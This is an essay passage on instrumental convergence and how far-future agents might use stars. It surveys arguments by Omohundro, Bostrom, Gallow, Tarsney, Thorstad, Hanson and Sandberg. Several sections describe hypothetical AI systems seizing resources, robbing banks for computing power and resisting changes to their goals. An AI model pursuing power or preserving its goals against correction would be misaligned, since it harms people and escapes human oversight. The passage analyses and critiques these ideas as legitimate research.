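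### Why very different goals might need the same things

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrates the prediction with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. With no other goals to restrain it, the robot would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he argued that most resources are ultimately in space, so these systems would hurry there because whoever arrives first can keep others out.

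Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its standard form. Applied to stars, it needs five premises:

1. Some agents have goals in the world and choose the actions they expect to serve those goals best.
2. Intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a very capable agent could want almost anything.
3. For most goals, more matter, energy and computation make success likelier or more complete.
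4. The agent can get these resources for less than they are worth to it.
5. Nothing else the agent cares about, and nobody able to stop it, stands in the way.

Omohundro supports the first premise with a theorem from economics. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person would drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. An agent avoids this if it maximises expected utility, which means scoring each possible outcome, weighting the score by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving machines to remove their own inconsistencies. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent loses little by keeping an inconsistency if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit it.

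Bostrom calls the second premise the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island or to calculating pi. The thesis is only that such minds are possible; it doesn't cover how often anyone would build one.

He supports the third premise by listing uses for extra resources. An agent could run its mind faster or for longer, make backups or build defences. For the fourth, he relies, as Tipler did, on how few resources it takes to build self-replicating probes, one of which, by copying itself, could gather resources from a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would therefore have a reason to harvest other stars, because it could use them to defend the planet and to calculate better ways of running it.

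The fifth premise is the most restrictive. Bostrom draws his conclusion about unlimited expansion for a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and says that competitors would complicate it in ways nobody fully understands. He also lists reasons a singleton might not develop a technology. One is that it could help rebels if the singleton lost control, which seems to apply to self-replicating probes that nobody can recall.

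### How much of a star four goals would use

An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have a use for every star. The Sun has about 10⁵⁷ atoms, ten times the figure Moravec used for the whole solar system. At his 100 atoms per bit, the Sun could store about 3 × 10⁵⁴ digits, and a second star of the same size would double the total. The agent would stop acquiring matter only when the expansion of the universe had carried the rest out of reach. An agent that maximises paperclips would want just as much matter but would turn it into paperclips, so unlimited demand for matter doesn't always turn stars into computers.

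Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. It can't be perfectly sure that it counted correctly, so it could use spare resources to keep checking. Suppose the agent starts with a one-in-ten chance of having made a mistake, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. If the agent considers each check as bad as a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure, it will stop after the eleventh, and eleven checks of 32 paperclips don't require a star's output. The checking goes on forever only if it has no relevant drawback, a condition Bostrom states. That condition is hard to meet, because building an industry around a star might itself endanger the paperclips. More checks also can't remove a doubt that affects all of them, such as whether the agent's senses work.

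The agent would need more resources to be nearly certain about the future. If it wanted its 32 paperclips to survive for ten billion years, it would have to deal with asteroids, the ageing of the Sun and possibly hostile visitors. Defences built with a star's output might help with all of these.

A civilisation with limited wants could meet them generously using very little of a star's output. Suppose it wants comfortable virtual lives for eight billion uploads. On the highest estimate of the brain's computing power, each upload would need about 10 watts with Drexler's processor. Together they would need 80 gigawatts, less than SpaceX hopes to add in a year. Running them for a trillion years would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in two hours. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would settle for enough to run its mind and some virtual reality, because it could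 find uses for more. That is true of an agent that always wants more, but an agent satisfied with enough has no reason to look for those uses. A civilisation that valued sustainability might deliberately limit its wants in this way.

A star offers so much power that a mild preference for early rewards does little to reduce the appeal of capturing its output. The Armstrong–Sandberg swarm takes 31 years to build. An agent that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year would value a payoff after 31 years at about a twentieth of the same payoff now. A twentieth of the Sun's output is still about a trillion times humanity's power use. An agent that valued power in proportion to its quantity would have to discount by more than 60 per cent a year before it valued the finished swarm no more than humanity's present supply.

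Discounting doesn't necessarily stop later expansion, either. Bostrom points out that for a probe launched 100 million years from now, discounting shrinks the present value of the resources used to launch it and the resources it gains by the same factor, apart from the delay between the two. If the agent values resources wherever they are, expanding to the next star can remain worthwhile indefinitely. But an agent has no use for a star if it wants something sooner than any star could help. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology first would only delay the milk.

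### What agents with unknown goals would choose

These four goals are hand-picked, and a different four could make stars look more or less attractive. Philosophers have tried to avoid this problem by asking how much anyone could predict about an agent's behaviour while knowing nothing about its goals. They disagree on the answer.

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that resources may be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. He adds that we can't assume a superintelligence would sacrifice little to get resources, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, and we are supposed to know nothing about that.

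He then imagines a superintelligence, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. They give each possible history of the world an independently drawn score, with no history favoured in advance. On these assumptions, if Sia had to choose once between converting a star and leaving it alone, she would be equally likely to prefer either.

Gallow does find some biases. Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance, and she often protects her desires from being changed. She also favours actions that allow more choices later. If she could take one of ten prizes, offered on ten successive days, she would have a 90% chance of turning down the first day's prize, because she would probably prefer a later one. This isn't a bias towards safety, since she might well play a round of Russian roulette if surviving it gave her another choice and the safe option ended the game. It is also unclear what keeping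 her options open would mean for a star, because a swarm would let her do more, but she couldn't recover the energy it used.

Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. However, none of Gallow's examples includes gathering resources now to choose from better options later, the situation Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

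Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, comes closer to that situation. He represents an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also lets the agent improve on the old lotteries in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Staying alive and gathering free information both increase power in at least the weaker sense. With some idealisation, so does acquiring all-purpose resources such as energy.

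But Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what such agents will choose, because which option is more powerful can depend on what the agent wants. With ten possible outcomes, for example, one option might let an agent rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4 and leave the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first option, which guarantees a good result, while the second gives it an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that likes just one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9.

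Tarsney thinks the instrumental argument predicts most when an agent could achieve almost absolute power, because nearly every agent that maximises expected utility would find this tempting. It predicts much less in a crowded world, where seeking power is risky. A lone superintelligence with millions of empty galaxies in reach is about as close to absolute power as an agent could get, so the argument is strongest where there is nobody to displace. Tarsney adds that power isn't always a contest. For example, if several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's choice, all of them have complete power over the toppings.

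Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that to show AI threatens humanity, one has to show that many agents would want power badly enough to disempower everyone else for good. Very few people want that. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this general point. A country can seek power without trying to obliterate all its competitors.

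Tarsney's partial reply is that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be drawn to power for its own sake as to dislike it, so these feelings need not cancel the general tendency. This reply depends on our ignorance, though. People train AI systems and evolution shapes species, so neither has random goals. When Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question doesn't establish what a much more powerful system would do.

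Thorstad makes a sharper objection to a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. They swap rewards between the situations an agent could be in and count how many of the resulting arrangements favour each choice. A machine that has been switched off can only stay off, so most arrangements favour staying on. Thorstad adds Dreamland, a large network of situations that the agent can't leave once it enters, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements favour going there. An agent that saw little difference between sheep-counting situations would have no special reason to go there, so counting situations would be a poor way to predict its behaviour. Similarly, a computer the size of the solar system has vastly more possible states than a small one, but its owner might not care about the difference.

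*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic problem that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds two existing accounts inadequate.

An agent that spent millions of years converting stars would have to keep wanting to, so goal preservation also matters here. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. A commenter on a forum post about the paper thought this was a debate over words, and that the worrying agent is one that cares about its goal as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. This is a good reply, since such an agent would resist losing the goal whether or not rationality required it to.

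### Eating the Sun

The 2025 blog post *On Eating the Sun* applies the instrumental argument to our own star. It predicts that within 10,000 years someone or something will turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into computers, fuel and other equipment. Bradbury's design leaves the star shining and collects its light. The post bases its reason for taking the star apart on the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, including the energy in its mass (E = mc²). Since reversible computers need not use up this energy quickly, the post treats the Sun mainly as material for computers. The Sun will give off only about 0.03 per cent of its mass-energy as light in the roughly five billion years it has left as an ordinary star.

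Lloyd's limit makes a whole star seem excessive, because it allows a single kilogram about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, roughly 500 million times Bradbury's estimate for an entire Matrioshka brain. But reaching that limit would require turning the kilogram completely into usable energy. A litre of radiation with that much energy would be at around 600 million kelvin, and nobody knows how to build a computer from it.

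A civilisation might also have less exotic reasons to dismantle a star, such as mining it for materials or saving its fuel. The Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium, but heavier elements such as carbon and iron make up more than 1 per cent of it, over 4,000 times the mass of the Earth. Dismantling would save fuel because a star burns hydrogen whether or not anybody uses the light. The Sun will burn only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it swells into a giant. Fusing all its hydrogen would release as much energy as the Sun would emit in about 70 billion years at its present brightness. In a forum post that contains some errors in physics, the pseudonymous SC2_Alexandros (2025) estimates that removing half of a star's mass would make it about 11 times dimmer and let it last nearly six times as long. The estimate uses a rule of thumb for stars heavier than the Sun. The civilisation could store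 the hydrogen it removed and burn it when needed.

The 10,000-year deadline is much less plausible than the motive. Lifting one kilogram clear of the Sun takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, so removing half the Sun's mass would take well over 10 million years of its total output. Fusing a small part of the hydrogen would provide enough energy. But to finish in 10,000 years, the machines would have to run at more than 1,000 times the Sun's present power and get rid of the heat.

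*On Eating the Sun* considers two kinds of future. In an uncoordinated one, many agents compete, and those with more machines have an advantage. This is the stronger half of the argument, because competitors would have a reason to dismantle the Sun even if they didn't want to do so for its own sake, and selection for fast expanders could add to the pressure. In a coordinated future, everyone acts together like a single agent with long-term plans. They might hesitate to do anything irreversible, but the post argues that they would dismantle the Sun anyway, because they could turn the machines into other machines later.

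That reassurance is incomplete. New machines can replace old ones, but nobody could recover the energy spent lifting the material or easily restore the Earth's sunlight. The post also says that a civilisation would need the computers partly for research, and that discovery would probably slow after the easy findings run out. A coordinated civilisation could therefore have little left to discover while it still had most of its star, and what it did next would depend on its values.

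### Lives lost to delay

The post says that a coordinated regime would want to develop technology quickly because of "astronomical waste". The phrase comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, who describes suns "heating empty rooms" when a civilisation could be using their energy to support people with good lives. He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars:

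minds = stars × operations a second per star / operations a second per mind

If each star supplies Bradbury's 10⁴² operations per second and each mind needs 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. This is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. He also gives an estimate for biological humans, with ten billion people around each star. The last two rows of the table repeat the calculation with other assumptions about brains and computers.

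| Assumption | Minds per star | Lives lost per century of delay | Lives lost per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological people only | 10¹⁰ | 10²³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bradbury's computer, 10¹⁷ operations per mind | 10²⁵ | 10³⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Bradbury's computer, 10¹⁴ operations per mind | 10²⁸ | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 300 K shell at the Landauer limit, 10¹⁷ one-bit operations per mind | 10³⁰ | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10³³ |

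The figures in the second and third rows are proportional to Bradbury's estimate, so if his computer turned out to be a thousand times slower, they would be a thousand times smaller. They also use the Sun's light output for every star. The average star in the Milky Way gives off about a third as much light, but that correction is small by comparison. Bostrom says the exact numbers matter less than the fact that they are huge.

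The biological estimate doesn't depend on Bradbury. It requires expanding to other stars, but building only enough at each to house ten billion people, so it gives no reason to turn star systems into computers. The moral case for conversion depends on the extra factor of 10¹⁵ that computers provide.

Bostrom concludes that safety is far more important than speed, even though these figures seem to call for haste. If the supercluster stays usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1 per cent of that time, the same expected loss as a 1 per cent chance of never colonising it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he considers each percentage point of reduced risk worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a century spent testing self-replicating probes would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of a permanent catastrophe by more than one in ten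 million. Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay, but according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use it for the loss if expansion fails altogether.

### Whether the lost lives count

Bostrom's main argument assumes that it is a loss when a happy person never comes into existence. People with a person-affecting view deny this, because they think we have obligations to people who exist or will exist but no duty to create more. For them, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of those already here. Bostrom estimated that loss at about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people then alive, which is terrible but comparable in scale to the harm from poverty or disease.

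He adds that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from colonisation if medicine could stop ageing. Even a 1 per cent chance of billions of years of life could be worth a great deal to them. But they would have to survive until then, so someone with a person-affecting view can't automatically put safety first and has to weigh the danger of moving too fast against the number of people who would die of old age during a delay.

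The value of extra lives or resources might also diminish as their number grows. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money, but he thinks future technology could offer better ways to turn resources into well-being, such as greater mental powers and longer lives. He argues that his conclusion about larger populations holds as long as some significant part of what matters keeps adding up, which is a large assumption. If value rose with the logarithm of the number of lives, going from 10¹⁰ people to 10³⁸ would multiply it by less than four. A single converted star with 10²⁵ minds would provide about two-thirds of the value of the whole supercluster, so there would be much less reason to convert the rest.

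Doubts about digital minds affect all the larger figures, because a supercluster full of uploads that felt nothing would contain no lives that Bostrom values. Bostrom's biological estimate does not depend on digital minds, but the problem still matters to anyone choosing between habitats and computers. Someone who maximised expected value would choose the computers if there were more than one chance in 10¹⁵ that digital minds were conscious and lived good lives. Many people would take this as a reason to distrust the method rather than to build the computers. Creating so many minds could also multiply suffering. Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that the future lives would be worth living, since most people think their own lives are. That seems reasonable for people who control their own surroundings, but less so for software that someone else owns and can copy or restart at will.

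Bostrom values the lives that computers might support, so he can accept some critics' objection that computation has no worth in itself. His argument gives moral reasons to people who share his values, but does little to show that other species or machines would share them. By his standard, some of the conversions that the instrumental argument predicts would be a waste. For example, an unconscious machine that rebuilt the whole Virgo Supercluster to calculate pi would use nearly all the available energy without supporting the lives he values.

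## Competition at the frontier: Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons"

The people or machines that travel farthest may not share the aims of whoever launched the first ships. If many groups set out with different goals, the fastest will keep reaching new stars first, and after enough journeys almost everyone at the frontier of settlement will be a fast traveller. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) built an economic model of this selection effect to work out how colonists would behave if nobody could stop the fastest from getting ahead. Astronomers had mostly relied on intuition about how advanced societies behave. Sagan and Newman, for instance, reasoned that violent civilisations would destroy themselves and that the survivors would be too peaceful to conquer a galaxy.

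### Seeds and oases

Hanson calls the places worth colonising "oases", which are probably stars with almost empty space between them. A colony begins when a seed lands at an oasis and starts using local material to build mines, factories and eventually a launcher. The colony then sends out its own seeds, many of which hit dust or break down on the way. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson allows a seed to be as small as a pollen grain or as large as a battleship.

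In the model, a star belongs to the first seed to reach it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce an earlier claim against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonies act independently and have varied preferences, and that the wave of settlement has been spreading long enough for slower groups to have dropped behind.

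Colonists at the leading edge then have to choose the strategy that will

maximise x / T, subject to G ≥ 1.

Here x is the distance from one oasis to the next, and T is the time from one landing to the next, including both the stay at the oasis and the flight. The ratio x/T is therefore the average speed of advance, which is always lower than the speed of the ships. G is the number of new colonies that each colony founds on average:

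G = N / A

N is the number of seeds a colony launches, and A is the number that must set out for one to survive the trip. N grows while the colonists stay and build, and shrinks if each seed takes more resources to make. A grows with distance, and also depends on the seeds' speed and hardness (how well they withstand the journey).

If G is less than 1, the lineage dies out. But G does not stay above 1 at the frontier either. An invented example shows why. Seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those still working fail every five light years. The colony grows quickly at first and then runs short of easy material. Each row of the table gives the distance at which exactly one seed survives.

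| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance flown (light years) | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 5 | 60 | 8% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| 150 | 1 million | 100 | 350 | 29% |
| 200 | 10 million | 116 | 430 | 27% |
| 300 | 20 million | 121 | 540 | 22% |

The colonists who leave after 150 years advance fastest. They could more safely send their million seeds only 50 light years, and about 1,000 would survive. They would have far more descendants, but would advance at only 20 per cent of light speed and take 150,000 years longer to cross the Galaxy. Any colonists who expect more than one seed to survive can get ahead by flying farther or leaving earlier, and eventually some will. This competition continues until, on average, one seed from each oasis survives. Hanson notes that plants face similar odds, since a plant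 may scatter thousands of seeds and leave one successor.

Because so many seeds die in flight, protecting them is very valuable. If the risk per light year is constant, halving it reduces A to its square root. Hanson calculates that a trillion plain seeds are worth the same as a million that are twice as hard, so colonists would be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each hard seed.

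The example also illustrates Hanson's result that the leaders wait until a colony's growth begins to slow before sending out seeds. While the colony is still growing fast, the extra seeds from another year at home outweigh the delay. He cautiously suggests that this might apply to us, in which case descendants who wanted to win the race would not leave the solar system in earnest until its economy had stopped accelerating.

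### What the leaders leave behind

Colonies at the frontier compete on speed, so they use only the resources that help them grow quickly. Hanson compares the wave of colonisation to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He thinks that collecting most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, might take too long to be worthwhile. In the 2008 chapter, he says that the long competition will not have selected "solar-system-sized Matrioshka Brains". Frontier colonists live more like wild animals or subsistence farmers, with few resources to spare for anything but growth and travel.

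Whether a Dyson swarm is too slow depends on how long it takes to build. If the 31-year Mercury timetable were right, the colonists in the example would have time to build a swarm and a good reason to do so, because it could power their launcher. If the heat limit stretched the work to 850 years, they would leave long before it was finished. Even a quickly built swarm would be a temporary power station rather than a computer, because its satellites would start to collide once the builders left and nobody was steering them.

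The first wave would also leave almost all of the star's energy unused. A colony that captured the Sun's whole output for 150 years would use about three parts in 100 million of the light the Sun has yet to emit. But it might well use up the asteroids and small planets, which later settlers would need to build collectors.

What happens next is less certain, and Hanson's two accounts differ. In the 1998 model, colonists who fall behind keep the preferences of their fast-moving ancestors, so they try to catch up. They find the best oases taken, so they accept worse ones and stay longer at each. They won't settle where growth would be too slow, so they leave some oases empty. The few left at an oasis after the main launch also want to leave as soon as they can. The region behind the frontier becomes quiet, with much unused material and the occasional untouched star system.

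In 2008, Hanson added a group of colonists who drop out of the race to expand and stay where they are. Competition selects only weakly against leaving them behind, because they can live on resources the launch did not use. If a few stayed at some oases, they could fill the neighbourhood fairly quickly, and the region would go from "dead and empty to lively and full". They might build Matrioshka brains, but competition at the frontier would give them no reason to prefer computers to farms or art, and Hanson describes their choices as "somewhat arbitrary".

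An arbitrary choice could still last a very long time. Hanson assumes that defending even a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources than invading it, so the first people to settle there could keep it indefinitely. If he is right about defence, the frontier race helps explain how a converted star system might persist, but it doesn't explain why anyone would have converted it.

*The Great Filter*, which Hanson wrote in the same year, explains the silent sky by concluding that almost nothing expands through space. Here he shows that a colonisation wave might have passed our region long ago and left most of it looking natural. He adds that such a wave should have removed the resources that support the fastest growth, and perhaps left debris. If a wave did pass, the solar system would have to be one of the rare oases it missed, because our asteroid belt seems to be the sort of material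 a seed would use.

Slower settlers also make the silence hard to explain, because they could follow the first wave and use what it left. Hanson notes that a second wave from the same origin would cover less than half the volume of the first if it moved at less than 79 per cent of its speed. But the older the first wave is, the less likely it seems that nobody has followed it into our region. Colonists who stayed where they settled make the silence even harder to explain. By 2008 Hanson could suggest only that powerful weapons, and oases hidden from them, might account for the silence.

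### Racing now, living later

In the model, people who spend resources on good lives seem bound to lose to people who spend them only on speed, which looks bleak for anyone who hopes to do something worthwhile with the stars. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, credits Carl Shulman with the first version of a more hopeful argument, made in 2012. A group could compete as hard as everyone else until its rivals could no longer threaten it, and then turn to its own values.

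Shulman imagined a race between Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and Locusts, who want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start creating happy lives. Their one handicap is that their probes have to carry instructions for what to do afterwards, which would take up a tiny part of each probe's memory. If the instructions slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years. Differences in luck would matter far more.

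Even this handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but the expansion of space puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so the race has an end. With no more galaxies to reach, the Eudaimonians would then have no reason to burn the last oases for speed.

This is a strong reply to the idea that good values must lose, but it doesn't remove the waste, because the Eudaimonians burn as many resources as the Locusts while the race lasts. They also have to keep their probes' goals from drifting, perhaps for billions of years, while the probes aren't acting on those goals. Hanson accepts part of the argument. He says colonists could divert a tiny fraction of resources at oases far behind the frontier and still stay competitive for a long time.

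Shulman's argument is stronger if the race has few stages, because selection needs many generations to work. At 100 light years a hop, crossing the Galaxy takes about 1,000 generations, and lineages that are 1 per cent faster would gain ten hops on the rest by the end. The Armstrong–Sandberg probes fly straight to their target galaxies and need only two or three generations of copying. Hanson excludes this by assuming that no seed can reliably travel a million light years in one voyage. If long direct flights are practical, selection has far fewer generations in which to work, and the values of the people who launch the probes matter more.

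### What extra speed costs

Few generations do not rule out a wasteful race, since rivals could still burn resources to make each flight faster. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, worked out how much speed a given stock of resources can buy. Suppose a group controls a mass R. It makes a fraction f of this into probes and converts the rest completely into energy to launch them. The available energy is (1 − f)Rc², and the probes' kinetic energy is (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is again 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/f, and therefore

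v = c√(1 − f²).

The table applies this formula to a flight of 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way.

| Mass made into probes | Mass burned for energy | Speed (share of light speed) | Years behind a beam of light on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 44% | 129,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 87% | 15,500 |
| 10% | 90% | 99.5% | 500 |
| 1% | 99% | 99.995% | 5 |

The first increases in speed save a lot of time, and later ones save very little. Going from the third row to the fourth cuts the mass of probes to a tenth and saves about 500 years. But if the first arrival takes everything, even a week's lead is decisive, so diminishing returns alone would not make rivals stop giving up probe mass for speed.

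Physical limits might cap a probe's speed. Even a probe with a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, must have 3.7 times its final mass when it starts braking if γ is 2, and about 20 times if γ is 10. Dust sets another limit. Sandberg assumes that a collision must not release more energy than it would take to break every chemical bond in the probe. On that assumption, a one-kilogram probe as strongly bonded as diamond could safely hit a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram at up to about 63 per cent of light speed, and a ten-kilogram probe could do so at up to about 97 per cent. Heavier shielding raises the limit, but radiation and heat become a problem at higher speeds.

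Below these limits, the richer side wins. Suppose two groups want to send identical fleets to the same stars. One has to use half its mass to build the fleet, while the other has twice the resources and uses only a quarter. By Sandberg's formula, the poorer group's probes travel at 87 per cent of light speed and the richer group's at 97 per cent. At a star 1,000 light years away, the richer group arrives about 120 years earlier. It can also arrive first at every other star, so if both sides know each other's plans, a modest advantage in resources can be enough to win them all.

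The poorer group could concentrate on a few good targets and send faster probes there. The richer group can match this if it finds out, so the poorer one has to rely on secrecy or on choosing targets at random. The poorer group might also stop to collect resources on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group reaches a star 200 light years away in 240 years, while the poorer one would need 361. If the poorer group first settles nearby systems and uses them to power a faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years. It has to spend at least seven years collecting resources, and it loses if it spends more than 40. The richer group could prevent this by claiming the nearby systems itself.

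A ship that launches later can still arrive first if it is fast enough to make up for the delay. Over a billion light years, a speed gain of one-billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. Sandberg therefore expects sensible rivals to wait to launch until their technology stops improving, although a weaker group might be tempted to leave early and in secret.

He concludes that civilisations pursuing speed would use only a small part of the resources within reach. The mass of one solar system, converted entirely into probes and energy, would be enough to send 540 billion tonnes of probes to each of the 10¹⁵ stars in a supercluster at 96 per cent of light speed. Nobody knows how to convert ordinary matter into energy so completely. A civilisation limited to fusion or starlight could send much less, but still far more than it needed, because the probes in the Armstrong–Sandberg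 plan weigh tonnes or less.

### Two halves of a galaxy

Sandberg makes an exception for groups that have already reached the speed limit. They can't make their probes any faster, but they can send more of them and hope that one gets through first. He compares these extra probes to lottery tickets, and sending them could consume any amount of resources.

A toy game from an online debate about Hanson's model shows how costly this could become. Two players, A and B, each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each chooses how much of its half to spend, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to their spending. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with

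(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b).

A does best when the last bit of resources it spends wins back an equal amount, which happens when b / (a + b)² = 1. The players are in the same position, so they spend the same amount, a = b = 0.25. Each keeps a quarter of the first galaxy and wins half of the second, ending with 0.75. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy, each would have had 1.

They can't rely on a truce, because each gains by cheating. If B burns only 0.01 of a galaxy, A's best reply is to burn 0.09. A then wins nine-tenths of the second galaxy and ends with 1.31 galaxies, while B ends with 0.59. The waste grows with the number of players. By the same reasoning, ten players who each own a tenth of the first galaxy would burn nine-tenths of it.

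The result depends on the rule that using more resources always wins a larger share. That rule would fail once every probe was travelling as fast as dust allowed, if whoever landed first could hold the star. If players reached that point after using 0.01 of a galaxy each, and the game were otherwise the same, each would stop there and end with 0.99. The dispute is therefore mostly about where using more resources stops helping.

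Neither of Hanson's papers estimates what fraction of a galaxy the race would burn, so neither settles this. The title "Burning the Cosmic Commons" suggests most of it, but the model is also compatible with less than a millionth. Critics of the pessimistic view point to the diminishing returns from speed and to how slowly a star gives up its energy, which limits how much a colony can burn if it leaves after a century or two.

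However, colonists could use their resources for more than speed. As unclaimed oases become scarce, Hanson's colonists put more resources into finding out which ones remain, and in the 2008 chapter they also put more into manoeuvring and fighting. Rivals who reach a star at almost the same time might fight over it, and in a fight, adding ships could keep helping long after making them faster had stopped helping. If defenders have the large advantage that both Hanson and Sandberg assume, such fights should be rare, and the loss is probably closer to that in the game with the limit. But nobody has tested that assumption, and a long-range weapon that took few resources to build could make settled stars unsafe even if it could not capture them.

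### Before the ships leave

Both players in the toy game would gain from a binding agreement, and real colonists might too. Hanson describes an extreme case in which a stable government gives all colonists nearly the same personality for a million years, and each colonist works to stop neighbours, descendants and even future selves from changing. Colonisation would be slow if these colonists all wanted it to be.

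Hanson thinks anyone who wants this kind of control must establish it early. While the home system is still growing and innovating quickly, it can pursue rule-breakers in ships with more resources and better technology. It loses this advantage once growth slows and everyone has the same technology. Suppose a runaway ship has a 100-year lead. If it flies at 50 per cent of light speed and its pursuer at 80, the pursuer catches up after about 130 light years. At 95 and 99 per cent, the chase covers more than 2,300 light years, and the runaway could found many colonies along the way. At equal speeds, the pursuer never catches up. Hanson's model also suggests that ambitious colonists will leave just as growth at home slows, when the government is losing its ability to catch them.

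Some coordination might survive later. Hanson imagines groups of related colonies that keep outsiders away from their path through space and avoid sending two seeds to the same star. This would save resources within each group, but the groups would still race one another. Sandberg warns that colonists who lose contact before agreeing on good rules could waste a great deal.

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a possible precedent. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they could support more people on the same land and tended to win conflicts over it. Assadi thinks that a race through space could end similarly, with the universe belonging to agents that mainly want to reproduce. Three things might prevent this: a world government, strong cooperation between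 separate powers, or such a large advantage for defenders that people could safely ignore their competitors. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each later probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Assadi doesn't offer numbers. If all three probabilities were equal, each would have to be below about 22 per cent to bring the product under 1 per cent, so dismissing the danger requires a good deal of confidence. However, the formula gives a minimum only if competition always wins when the three safeguards are missing. A galaxy that probes could fill in one or two direct flights might escape a long evolutionary race without any of them.

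Cooperation can work without a government on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They could see who was fishing where, so they were able to enforce the system themselves. Colonists 100 light years apart would see a violation a century late, so the rules would probably have to be built into the probes before launch. Assadi mentions that rivals might jointly design robots to enforce a treaty, but warns that one side could sabotage them. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote nuclear inspection software that looked honest but secretly gave false results. The winner's program could pass off an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead.

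A deal might also favour whichever side is more willing to risk disaster. Suppose a cautious group and a ruthless group are competing for a galaxy. Each scores 3 if it wins and 0 if a war ruins the galaxy. If its rival wins, the cautious group scores 2, because it would rather someone used the galaxy, and the ruthless group scores 0. The cautious group has the first chance to attack, followed by the ruthless group. An attacker has a 60 per cent chance of winning the galaxy and a 40 per cent chance of ruining it. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of winning.

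The ruthless group will attack if it gets the chance, because attacking gives it an expected score of 1.8 rather than 1.5. Knowing this, the cautious group expects 1.2 if it waits, 1.8 if it attacks and 2 if it surrenders, so it surrenders. This avoids any burning, but it leaves the galaxy to the ruthless group, which cares less about ruining it.

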